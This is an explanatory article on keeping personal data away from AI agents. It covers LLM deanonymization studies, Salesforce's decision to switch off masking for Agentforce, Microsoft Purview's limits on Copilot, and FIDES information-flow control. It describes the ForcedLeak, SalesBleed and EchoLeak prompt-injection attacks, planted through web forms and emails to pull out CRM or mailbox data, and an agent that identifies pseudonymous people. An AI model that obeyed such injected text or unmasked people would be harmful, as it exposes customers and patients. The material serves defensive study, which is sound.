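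That rate is hard to apply elsewhere because the attack had labelled notes from the same hospital to learn from and a database that contained every patient. A larger population would also put more people in each matching group and so lower the rate, but Jiang and colleagues apply the same rate to 278 million urban Americans and conclude that accepting it would expose over 800,000 people. On the other hand, BERT is tiny by current standards, and the attack used only its six predictions, ignoring details such as hobbies and accidents that a capable agent with web access would use.

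Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. It identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a set of research interviews, from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. Its precision was high, and it matched work that would take a human investigator hours. The team also built a method for linking two large collections of text. A language model extracts clues to identity from each person's text, a search by similarity of meaning finds candidates, and the model then reasons about the best ones to reject false matches.

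The agent's success with Hacker News posts and interviews applies best to medical notes with many biographical details, such as Dorothy's. People write about their jobs and projects in many public places, but few details from a hospital visit appear anywhere next to a name. HHS makes the same point about blood pressure and laboratory results, which may be unique to a patient but are rarely available to outsiders.

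An agent can also reveal a patient's identity over several messages, even if a filter that checks each message separately approves them all. *PrivMeSA* describes tests for medical agents that consult remote specialist models. A text match counts direct disclosures, such as the patient's surname. To measure re-identification, another language model reads all the messages from a visit and combines facts such as vital signs, the main complaint and the number of earlier visits. The patient counts as identifiable if these facts fit ten or fewer people.

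### Whether a capable reader makes the list obsolete

Safe Harbor uses a fixed list of details that identify people. This was reasonable when an attacker had to match details such as birth dates or ZIP codes across two tables. A language model can use any detail in the text, and it can process thousands of notes cheaply. Adding horse ownership to the list wouldn't help much, because a different detail might identify the next patient.

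Jiang and colleagues argue that even the medical content of a note reveals something about identity, because diagnoses vary by neighbourhood, and that removing all such clues would make the note useless. They quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who wrote in 2009 that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous "but never both".

The argument shows that no fixed list can guarantee anonymity, which HHS already concedes, but it doesn't make the list obsolete. Given only the diagnosis, the model guessed a patient's borough slightly better than chance, and a borough has hundreds of thousands of residents or more. If the names had stayed in the notes, an attacker with the hospital's database could have identified nearly everyone, instead of 0.34 percent. The list still provides most of the protection against a casual reader, even if it doesn't protect some patients with unusual lives.

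Some legislators want a stricter standard. On August 4, a Senate committee reported the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to the full chamber. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the bill would require at least Expert Determination, so Safe Harbor alone would no longer be enough. It would also require HHS to write binding rules on how much health data companies can use to train and operate AI. The summary in the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act* describes protections for data that HIPAA generally doesn't cover, such as data from health apps and wearable devices. Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act* noted that the original version could also change HIPAA's own standard. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

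### Access, vaguer details and the agent's task

One alternative to a longer list is to control who reads the data. HIPAA already does this with the limited data set, which can keep exact dates, towns and full ZIP codes. It can be used only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must agree not to identify or contact anyone in it. Jiang and colleagues similarly recommend stricter vetting and regular audits for riskier data.

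A hospital can use software to enforce some of these limits on an agent. An attacker needs a source that connects details to names, and Lermen and colleagues' agent could search the internet for one. An agent that reads notes without web search or a patient directory lacks most such sources, although its model may have memorized details about some people during training. This protection ends if the agent passes the notes to someone who can search.

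HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard also requires hospitals to decide which staff need which categories of data, and it bars them from using an entire medical record without a specific justification. A hospital that applied the same standard to a scheduling agent could give it Dorothy's mobility needs and appointment but not her medication.

Another option is to make details vaguer. Experts commonly replace ages with ranges and ZIP codes with larger areas until each record fits at least $k$ people, a property called k-anonymity. "A woman over 75 from the Midwest who broke her hip in a fall" could be any of thousands of people. That description is still useful for studying hip fractures, but not for studying riding accidents.

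*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) compared vaguer values, such as age ranges, with placeholders. Neither leaked any original values, but the leak test checked only for exact matches, so it can't show whether a reader could infer them. A model answered 3.3 percent of questions about exact values when given the vaguer values and none when given placeholders. Both figures are low because the scoring gives little credit for a correct age range, which might be all a real task needs.

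Measuring how easily identities can be inferred requires an attack. *DP-IPI* (2026), which rewrites indirect identifiers in clinical notes, uses a demanding one. The attacker learns to tell 500 people apart using background information that a language model extracted from the original notes, then tries to match 50 rewritten notes to the right people. Random guessing would succeed 0.2 percent of the time.

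*Conformal Privacy Auditing* proposes running such an attack before release. For each document, a simulated attacker produces a shortlist of people that contains the real patient with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the list has only three names, the hospital can withhold the document or make it vaguer. This gives Expert Determination a number with a statistical guarantee. However, the guarantee applies only to the simulated attacker, and a better model might later produce a shorter list from the same document.

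The agent's task also matters. An agent that books Dorothy's physiotherapy may be able to work out who she is, but it has no reason to try. HIPAA reflects this distinction to some extent, since a limited data set can be shared only with recipients who promise not to identify anyone in it. In ordinary work, an agent may be able to infer sensitive facts but isn't asked to, which is a good reason not to treat every capable model as an attacker.

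It is less reassuring when an attacker is involved. An attacker could use a prompt injection to instruct the agent to identify the patient, and anyone who later obtains the agent's logs could ask another model who the patient is. An agent can also infer sensitive facts during a normal task. When summarising Dorothy's note, it might write "history of depression" where the original mentions only sertraline, much as the agents in AgentLeak turned diagnostic codes into plain words. The hospital could instruct the agent not to do this, but withholding the drug's name from it would be more reliable.

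## Salesforce switches off masking for its agents

Withholding a drug's name does little harm when an agent only has to book an appointment, but other tasks require the hidden detail. For that reason, Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records (CRM), doesn't mask the data its agents read, although it still offers masking in its simpler AI features.

### Masking by pattern and by field

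Salesforce masks data in the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of gateways between its customers' data and language models. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* describes two kinds of masking. Pattern-based masking looks for text that resembles an identifier, such as a US Social Security number. Field-based masking relies on the database's metadata. If an administrator has classified a field as sensitive, the Trust Layer masks any value from that field in a prompt.

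When the model replies, the Trust Layer restores the original values. In the example from Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, a training page, the name Jim becomes "Person_0" in the prompt and Jim again in the answer, so the user never sees the placeholder. (*LLM Data Masking* describes the stand-ins as fictional but realistic values, but the training pages show placeholders.)

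Pattern-based masking also uses machine learning, so its name is misleading, like the "rule-based" label on Presidio. By default, it covers names, email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and Social Security numbers. An exercise in Salesforce's *Configure LLM Data Masking Policies* has the learner put an invented customer's details into a prompt and check that all of these are masked. The company name is left unmasked until the learner switches on masking for it. The learner then changes the card number to an invalid one, which goes to the model unmasked. Salesforce presents this as correct behaviour, but it presumably means that mistyped card numbers also reach the model, as they do with Presidio.

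Field-based masking gives a stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on what a value looks like. If the software company in the earlier example had a field for preferred names and classified it as sensitive, the Trust Layer would mask "Maggs" whenever the name came from that field, even though no pattern could identify it. RDA Digital, a consultancy, reports that administrators can choose fields by compliance category, such as HIPAA, by sensitivity level, or by whether Salesforce's Shield product encrypts them. They can therefore list in advance what the filter will catch, as long as someone has classified every field correctly.

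The promise doesn't cover free text. Margaret typed her card number, API key, nickname and family news into one box, and a label on that box applies to all of them. The company must therefore either mask the whole ticket or rely on pattern-based masking. Salesforce warns developers that no model can guarantee 100 percent accuracy, and that data from several countries can make some patterns harder to detect.

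### The reasons for switching it off

Salesforce says it disabled masking for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, because masking adds latency and hinders the agent's planning and actions. It also says many customers saw less accurate responses with masking on.

Its example is a user who asks an agent to look up one account and list similar ones. Suppose the account is a furniture maker with revenue of $4 million, and the revenue field is masked. The model receives only a placeholder, so it can't write a database query for companies of about the same size. Software could replace the placeholder with the real figure inside the query, but that would find only companies with exactly the same revenue. The model needs the approximate figure to write a query for revenue between $3 million and $5 million.

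A programmer could get around this by building a tool that takes an account's ID and makes the comparison inside the database, so the model would never need the figure. But someone would have to anticipate each kind of request, and customers buy agents largely to avoid that.

Masking can also spoil answers in ordinary prompts. Salesforce's training page describes a user who wants help downloading an Amazon app. If the Trust Layer masks "Amazon" as a company name, the model can't tell which app the user means. In another example, the Trust Layer mistakes a ten-digit order number for a phone number and masks it, so the model can't tell which order to summarise.

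Salesforce's article gives no measurements, so it's hard to tell how much accuracy its agents lost. Latency looks like the weakest of the three reasons. Jathanna measured about 26 milliseconds per query for SurrogateShield, which detects and replaces personal data on a laptop, while a typical model call takes 600 to 2,000 milliseconds. Salesforce's detector may be slower.

A limit on context length could matter more. Salesforce says in its developer documentation that turning on masking restricts every model to 65,536 tokens, even those that can accept more. This would seriously handicap an agent that has to read a long case history.

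At least one competitor, ServiceNow, does mask data for its AI agents, as it does for its other AI features. ServiceNow's *Exploring Data Privacy for Now Assist* says that the masking uses only regular expressions and can't detect sensitive data from context. A filter that hides ID numbers and email addresses probably disrupts an agent's planning less than one that also hides the names of people and companies, but it lets the model see more sensitive data.

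*LLM Data Masking* dates the decision only to "last year". The article was probably published in 2025, because it describes field-based masking, which Salesforce listed among the new features of its Spring '25 release. That would put the decision in 2024, the year Agentforce launched. If so, Agentforce has never had field-based masking, which is the more predictable kind.

Masking still appears to be switched off for Salesforce's agents. *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer* calls it "currently disabled for agents", and Salesforce's training page about masking still had the same notice in July 2026. However, one press account, Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, describes the Trust Layer as part of the company's security architecture for agents and says that it removes personal data before external models receive it. Customers who read only that account might believe that masking protects their agents.

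### What Salesforce relies on instead

Salesforce's zero-retention agreements with the major model providers forbid them to keep customers' data or train on it. Unlike masking, the agreements don't limit what data the providers receive, and customers can't easily check that the providers comply.

The company also planned to host models inside its own network, starting with Anthropic's Claude, run through Amazon's Bedrock service, so customer data would never leave what Salesforce calls its trust boundary. This would remove much of the reason for masking, since no outside provider would receive the prompts. But the agent would still read all of that data and could repeat it to the wrong person.

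Of these measures, only access controls reduce what the agent can read. Salesforce strengthened them on December 3, 2026, with a feature called Agent Identity. In *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026), Salesforce's chief marketing officer, Desiree Motamedi, says she gives some agents the same permissions she has. With Agent Identity, she can let an agent read her account details and draft an email but not send it.

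These limits are rules, and they can give the same kind of guarantee as field-based masking. They also have the same gap, because an agent that is allowed to read a support ticket can read whatever the customer typed in it.

### ForcedLeak

In September 2025, Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a chain of vulnerabilities in Agentforce with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, attackers could have used indirect prompt injection to steal CRM data. They could have planted their instructions through a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise* lists email addresses, sales pipeline information and historical records among the data attackers could have accessed.

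Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Salesforce had fixed the problem by September 8, 2025, a little over two weeks before the disclosure. Salesforce stopped agents from sending output to web addresses that weren't on a trusted list, and regained control of an expired domain that attackers could have used. The fix therefore limited where agents could send data, but they could still read as much as before.

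A year later, Zenity Labs disclosed another set of vulnerabilities, called SalesBleed, that bypassed the list. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the attack also started from a public enquiry form and could expose company names and deal sizes without anyone clicking anything. Zenity noted that an attacker could have requested any data the agent's query tool could reach. Salesforce completed its fix on August 18, 2026.

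The list of trusted addresses is a rule, and its guarantee failed because data could leave by a path the list didn't cover. Restricting what the query tool can read would limit the damage even if another path were found, since an agent that sorts new enquiries has little need to see the value of every deal.

Masking might not have prevented either attack. Salesforce designed it to hide data from the model's provider, and the Trust Layer restores the real values in the model's output. If it restored them before the output reached the attacker, the attacker would still receive real email addresses. Masking would help only if the software checked the destination before restoring anything. The case for masking agents' data therefore depends mostly on how much a company trusts the model provider.

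### How much a prompt can lose

Salesforce chose what to remove differently from Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, which largely explains why their results seem to conflict. In the researchers' experiment, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, GPT-5 answered chat prompts just as well without most of the sensitive passages.

In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks for a travel itinerary. The user wants to visit San Francisco and Yosemite National Park in California, and has booked flights from Houston for January 25 and 28. The four places and two dates make six sensitive passages, and the search can keep each one, make it vaguer or remove it.

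It starts by changing one passage at a time. Without "San Francisco", the model asks for more information, so the search rules out removing that passage. The same happens with Yosemite. If a vaguer version had failed too, the search would have marked the passage as one to keep. Two passages now have two options each and the other four have three:

$$2^2 \times 3^4 = 324$$

The search starts with the most heavily redacted of these 324 versions. If the answer is worse than the original answer, the search restores one passage by one step, for example by replacing a removed detail with a vague description, and tries again. It tests the least revealing versions first and stops when an answer is no worse than the original. In the example, the version it stops at names Yosemite, describes San Francisco and Houston vaguely, and omits California and both dates.

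Most of the judgements are automated. GPT-4o flags the sensitive passages and checks whether an answer is good enough. A small model the team trained picks which of two versions reveals less. Its picks matched people's choices 71 percent of the time, or 89 percent where people mostly agreed with each other. So "least revealing" is an approximation, and people often disagree about which version reveals less.

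Zhou and colleagues ran the search with nine models, on 315 chat prompts and 218 multiple-choice questions about medicine and law. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Chat: removed | Chat: made vaguer | Chat: kept | Exam questions: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
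| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

More capable models generally needed less information, though all of these models are now old. The exam results are less surprising than they look, because the researchers used only questions that every model had answered correctly five times in a row, and the answers to such questions seldom depend on a name or a date.

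Other models trying to guess the removed passages from the rest of the prompt recovered only 2.7 to 7.7 percent of them, depending on the dataset, and 5.6 to 14.9 percent of the passages that the search had made vaguer.

Some of the results support Salesforce's decision. Masking every sensitive passage, as a simple filter would, often made the answers worse. The high removal rates came from a search that chose which passages to keep by repeatedly running the model on different versions of the prompt. This would be far too slow and expensive for ordinary use, even if it were safe to send the model the full prompt first.

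When models had to choose in advance, most shared too much because they made passages vaguer even where removing them would have worked. Telling them that removal protects privacy better didn't change this. On the medical questions, nearly all the predictions revealed more than the search had found necessary. The researchers suggest training a small model on the results of the search so that it could filter prompts on the user's device.

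### Why an agent may need more

Zhou and colleagues selected self-contained chat prompts with a clear task and excluded those that were mostly code. Masking probably hinders an agent more, because its work differs from these prompts.

The model in the travel example can do without dates because it only has to write an itinerary, and software can put the dates back afterwards. If an agent had to book the trip, software could also restore the dates in its request to the hotel's website, but the agent couldn't work out whether leaving a day earlier would avoid the weekend prices. Salesforce's agent has the same problem when it looks for similar accounts.

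An agent also discovers what information it needs as it works. Removing Margaret's surname might be harmless until the billing tool returns two customers called Margaret. Searching her original message couldn't reveal this problem, because the tool hadn't replied yet.

Small losses can add up over many steps as well. Suppose masking spoils 2 percent of steps, independently of each other, and a task takes 20 steps. The chance that none of them goes wrong is

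$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

so a filter that barely affects single answers could spoil a third of the tasks. This is an illustration and not a measurement. A good agent would notice some of the errors and recover.

AgentLeak provides one of the few measurements of masking's effect on task completion, which fell by 4.7 percentage points. That drop matters, but it doesn't seem large enough to justify switching off masking for every agent. However, the benchmark's scenarios specified which fields each task required. Salesforce would have to work that out for every request, which is what task-based filters such as Minim try to do.

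A company could still mask data that agents almost never need to reason about, such as Social Security numbers and API keys. Salesforce could have kept masking for those and switched it off for company names and revenue. Salesforce doesn't explain in its article why it disabled masking for all types.

### Placeholders, surrogates and encryption

How much masking hinders the agent also depends on what replaces the hidden value. A filter that finds Margaret's card number can replace it with a placeholder such as [CARD_1]. It can also use a surrogate, which is a realistic but false value, such as a different number that passes the Luhn check. Or it can encrypt the card number into another 16-digit number.

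Placeholders are the simplest to handle. They show the model that something is missing, and software can easily find [CARD_1] in the reply and replace it. But a placeholder keeps only the type of data, and the model may copy it into its output, for example by addressing a letter to "[PERSON]".

SurrogateShield avoids this by replacing sensitive values with surrogates. It might replace a user's name with "Ashley Wise" before sending a query, then restore the real name in the answer. It keeps two copies of the conversation, so the user sees the real values and the model provider receives only surrogates, including in later messages.

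Jathanna used an automatic similarity score to compare the meaning of each altered query with that of the original. Queries with surrogates scored 94.85 percent, and those with Presidio's placeholders scored 81.59 percent. These scores are weak evidence of how much either method harms performance on a task, because the test didn't measure the quality of the model's answers. A sentence with a false name also naturally resembles the original more than one with a tag in brackets does. The queries were synthetic, and Jathanna tuned the detector's thresholds on them.

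A test of whether a model could recover the hidden values is also weak evidence for surrogates over placeholders. Claude Haiku, a small model, recovered 3 of 196 values from messages with placeholders and none from messages with surrogates. If both methods were equally safe, all three recoveries would still come from the same method about a quarter of the time.

Surrogates have their own risks, especially for agents. A user will probably notice a placeholder that the software fails to restore, but a false name left in a letter looks normal, and a false email address could belong to a stranger. SurrogateShield looks first for the exact surrogate, then for parts of it, and then for similar text. It restored every surrogate in Jathanna's test, but Jathanna warns that it may miss one if the model rephrases it.

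A false value can also make the answer wrong. If a user asks for pharmacies near an address, replacing it with a random one would produce useless results. SurrogateShield therefore changes only the house number, by between 2 and 8, unless the query involves a sensitive subject such as abortion or domestic violence. This keeps the results useful but reveals the user's street, so here too the filter has to determine what the task needs.

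Preempt, a system that Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues presented in 2025, uses format-preserving encryption. This method uses a secret key to turn a card number into another string of 16 digits, and anyone who has the key can reverse it. The software doesn't need a table of stand-ins, and the same key can give the same result at every step of an agent's task. Both the agent and the provider can then recognise that two records concern the same card without seeing its number.

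Encryption suits values that the model only has to copy or match. It would make a revenue figure useless, because the encrypted number has no relation to the real one. For numbers whose size matters, Preempt adds random noise under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the output can reveal about the original. Revenue of $4 million might become $3.8 million, which is slightly wrong but would still let an agent find companies of similar size.

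These methods can offer mathematical guarantees that placeholders and surrogates from an ordinary generator usually lack, but only for values that a detector has already found. If the detector finds 95 percent of the sensitive values, the other 5 percent reach the model as plain text, however strong the encryption is. In Margaret's ticket, Preempt could protect the card number very well and still send "Maggs" and the mention of dialysis unchanged.

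## Confidentiality labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Companies were trying to find sensitive data in their files long before they had AI agents. Many use data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects sensitive data and blocks its movement according to policy. For example, it might stop an employee from emailing a customer list to a stranger. Microsoft's DLP software, Purview, now also controls what Microsoft 365 Copilot can read. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files.

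Under Purview's main rule for Copilot, an administrator picks a confidentiality label, and Copilot must not use the content of anything that has it. Enforcing the rule doesn't require judging the text, but a person or software must first apply the labels and can apply them incorrectly.

### How Purview recognises sensitive data

Purview's basic detectors are called sensitive information types. Microsoft describes them as pattern-based classifiers that use regular expressions or keywords. Like Presidio's recognisers, they can also use checksums and nearby words, so one would easily find the card number in Margaret's support ticket.

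A pattern can't distinguish a customer's number from any other number in the same format. Purview's exact data match instead searches for values from the company's own records. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes the process. The company prepares a table of up to 100 million rows, which it can refresh daily. Software adds an extra value, called a salt, to each value in the table and hashes the result, and the company uploads only the hashes. When Purview scans a document, it hashes the strings it finds and compares them with the uploaded hashes.

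The company chooses one field, such as the Social Security number, as the primary element. Purview uses an ordinary pattern to find strings that could be Social Security numbers, then checks whether they are in the table. If one is, Purview looks nearby for other values from the same row. Microsoft's example uses a first name, a last name and a date of birth, which can appear in $2^3 - 1 = 7$ combinations. Purview assigns the match a higher confidence when it finds more supporting evidence.

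Exact matching prevents most false alarms. If a company has 100,000 customers, a random nine-digit number has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching one of their Social Security numbers. But exact matching can't find anything that the pattern misses, because Purview never looks those strings up. An email with a patient's name and diagnosis but no Social Security number wouldn't match, even if the table contained the name and diagnosis. The hashes provide limited protection, because a thief who had both the hashes and the salt could try all one billion possible nine-digit numbers.

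Trainable classifiers are learned filters that can recognise kinds of document with no fixed format. According to Microsoft, a company supplies examples that belong to a category and examples that don't, then corrects the classifier's predictions on other items. Custom classifiers support only English. Microsoft warns that classifiers can miss sensitive items and flag harmless ones.

A sensitivity label is a tag on a file or email, such as "Internal" or "Highly Confidential". Employees can apply it by hand, or Purview can apply it automatically when it detects certain data.

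### What the Copilot policy blocks

Before Microsoft introduced the DLP policy, a label could stop Copilot from using a protected file's content, but Copilot could still find the file through its metadata, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from Processing* (2025). The policy became generally available in June 2025.

Copilot runs with the permissions of the person using it, so it should never show people files they couldn't open themselves. The policy further restricts what Copilot can use within those permissions. Microsoft documents the rules on labels and prompts, and added the one on external email in 2026:

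| What the rule looks for | Where it looks | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A sensitivity label | Stored files and emails | Copilot doesn't use the content |
| A sensitive information type | Text typed into a prompt | Copilot gives no answer, or answers without searching the web |
| An external sender | Emails | Copilot doesn't use the email |

Purview therefore checks prompts for patterns and stored files for labels, but not the other way round. If an employee types Margaret's card number into Copilot, Purview can block the prompt. If the number is in an unlabelled file on the company's SharePoint site, the policy doesn't stop Copilot from reading it. A pattern match can protect that file only if it first triggers automatic labelling.

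The documentation also lists several gaps. Purview can't scan files that someone uploads with a prompt. The label rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and it covers stored files only in SharePoint Online and OneDrive. Copilot can still cite a blocked file, so a file name such as "March redundancies" could itself reveal confidential information.

Since July 2026, Copilot has shown a standard message when a policy restricts some content, according to Microsoft (2026). Without the message, a user might mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one.

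### A strict rule on incomplete labels

Suppose a company has 10,000 confidential files and 70 percent of them have the right label. Even if Purview enforces its rule perfectly, Copilot can read the other 3,000. In general, if a share $\ell$ of the confidential files has the label, and the rule works for a share $e$ of those, the share that Copilot can read is

$$1 - \ell e$$

If 70 percent of the files are labelled, raising enforcement from 99 to 100 percent lowers the exposed share only from 30.7 to 30 percent. Labelling another 10 percent of the files lowers it to about 21 percent, even if enforcement stays at 99 percent.

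Automatic labelling could find many of the missing files. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of the 3,000 and misses 600. If the company also has 90,000 harmless files and the classifier wrongly labels 2 percent of them, Copilot loses access to 1,800 harmless files.

These figures are hypothetical, but the problem applies to any rule based on labels. Purview's guarantee covers only files with a certain label, and a manager who reads the policy could easily think it covers all confidential files. The unlabelled files probably aren't a random sample, since they're likely to include old files and the work of departments that never got into the habit of labelling.

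### The bug in Sent Items and Drafts

In early 2026, the rule failed even for correctly labeled emails. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory, CW1226324, which attributed the failure to a "code issue". Copilot Chat, the assistant's chat interface, could pick up emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Other folders appeared unaffected.

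The Stack saw Microsoft's alerts to customers and gives the fullest timeline:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 21 | Start date that Microsoft later gave for the problem |
| February 3 | Microsoft logged the problem, found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours |
| February 10 | Microsoft reported that the fix was still rolling out |
| February 18 | Microsoft was contacting some of the affected users |
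| February 19 | The fix was still reaching the remaining systems |

Nobody outside Microsoft seems to know exactly when the bug began. The Stack couldn't tell whether January 21 was the date of a faulty update or of the first complaints. Office 365 IT Pros and Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* say customers first reported the bug that day, in which case it may have started earlier. TechInformed notes that public copies of the incident record don't give the number of organisations or emails involved.

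Microsoft later announced that it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. It said the bug hadn't given anyone "access to information they weren't already authorized to see", and that the affected emails were ones users had written themselves, in their own folders.

That is probably true, but it's a weak defence. It would be equally true without the policy, because Copilot always runs with the user's permissions. Companies use the policy to keep some content out of Copilot even when the user is allowed to read it.

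They can have good reasons for this. A law firm might have promised a client that no AI system would process its documents. A user might also paste Copilot's summary of a confidential email into a new message without the label, and the recipient wouldn't know it was confidential. Other people's information could be involved too. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says Copilot could presumably read whole threads in those folders, including emails the user received, though Microsoft's statement mentions only content the user wrote.

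Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact". Administrators' settings stayed in place but didn't keep labelled emails in two folders out of Copilot. Microsoft conceded that it had not meant Copilot to behave this way. It didn't answer The Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries within them.

The emails were labeled correctly, and Microsoft's documentation makes no exception for Sent Items or Drafts. The failure was therefore in the code, which is the hardest part of the guarantee for customers to check.

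They can test the result, though. After the fix had arrived, Office 365 IT Pros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. A company could run the same test in every mail folder each day. A rule that fails for one labelled email in a folder is likely to fail for most of the others, so a few test messages reveal far more about a rule than about a learned filter.

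### EchoLeak and email from outsiders

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is another reason to keep confidential content out of Copilot. An outsider could send an email containing text that made Copilot leak data it had access to, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft's trained detector for such text didn't prevent the attack. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability and said no customers had been affected.

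Other trained defences are also easy to defeat. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which attacks defeated one combination of trained defences every time and twelve other defences nearly as easily.

A working label policy would have kept labelled files out of an EchoLeak attacker's reach, but it would have done nothing for unlabelled ones.

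The rule on external email instead stops Copilot from processing any email from an external domain, so it doesn't have to recognise attacks. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes it as an addition to the existing rules on labels, prompts and web searches. It's off by default and still in preview. Microsoft has postponed the general release to June 2027, according to its *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026).

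This rule would suit a finance department better than a support team, which couldn't use Copilot on customers' emails. Attackers could also still get in by other routes, such as a shared document or a colleague's hijacked account.

### Labels that follow the data

Purview's label rule controls which items Copilot can use. FIDES, a Microsoft research system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also controls what an agent can do with data after reading it. Its labels follow the data through every step of the agent's work.

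Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label can be a list of people who may read the data. When the agent combines several pieces, the result gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. The result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

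$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

so the software won't let it reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could have replied by itself.

The software can label a reply without recognising the sales figures in it, so a paraphrase or translation gets the same label as the original. This is a big advantage over filters that search an agent's output, which miss data that the model has rephrased. The disadvantage is that a reply containing none of the figures, such as one about lunch, gets that label too.

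Ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, is allowed only in a trusted context, meaning the model hasn't read any untrusted text. A tool that sends data out can send it only to permitted readers. In the researchers' tests, most sending tools could also send data to anyone if the context was trusted. This looser rule still stops an attacker from sending secrets out, but the model could send them to the wrong person by mistake.

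### Variables the planning model cannot read

With these checks alone, an agent that has read one outside email can't make another payment for the rest of the task. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted values in variables. The planning model, which chooses the next step, sees only the variables' names. It can pass a name to a tool, and the software then fills in the real value.

In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise a Paris hotel's reviews and reserve a room if its rating is above 4. The planning model receives a variable that holds the reviews. It calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise them and check whether the rating is above 4. Both answers go into new variables. The planning model opens only the yes-or-no answer and makes the reservation. Its reply to the user includes the summary variable, which it never opens.

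Strictly speaking, the yes-or-no answer is also untrusted, because it comes from the reviews. FIDES can allow an exception for such short answers because a yes or no can't contain new instructions, although a fake review could still make the answer wrong. The researchers didn't use this exception in their main tests.

Variables are more flexible than the placeholders in Salesforce's masking because the second model can answer questions about what they contain. It could read a hidden revenue figure and write a suitable range into a database query. But the second model has to read the real figure, so this doesn't help a company that distrusts its model provider.

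In the tests, FIDES hid values only because they were untrusted, so the planning model could read a trusted document full of confidential data. Only the checks on tool calls limited where that data could go. As tested, FIDES therefore did more to control what leaves an agent than to keep confidential data out of its context.

### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging app Slack. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same setting. Against an unprotected agent running GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. With variables but no checks, 21 succeeded. With the checks on, none succeeded, even against a basic agent without variables. The variables let the agent complete more of its tasks while the checks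 are on.

These counts exclude some results that the benchmark scored as successful attacks, including three against FIDES. The researchers excluded cases where the checks had blocked the tool call or where the rules permitted the action. They also excluded attacks that only changed what the agent wrote, such as making it recommend a particular place. FIDES doesn't try to prevent those.

The labels were also unrealistically good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. A real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not whether a company could get them right.

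These are the shares of tasks that agents completed without any attack, using OpenAI's o1 model:

| Setting | No protection | Checks only | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 16 percent more tasks than a basic agent, meaning 16 percentage points more than an agent under the same checks. Its completion rate is about 23 points lower than that of an unprotected agent. With GPT-4o, it was 34 points lower, at 50 percent instead of 84. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

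A better model can't recover all of the loss, though, because the checks block some tasks on purpose. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. If the checks allowed that, anyone able to edit the file could decide where the money goes.

Hiding data can also lead to poor decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could see the amounts and dates, but the descriptions were hidden in variables. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was high and changed the password without reading the description, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

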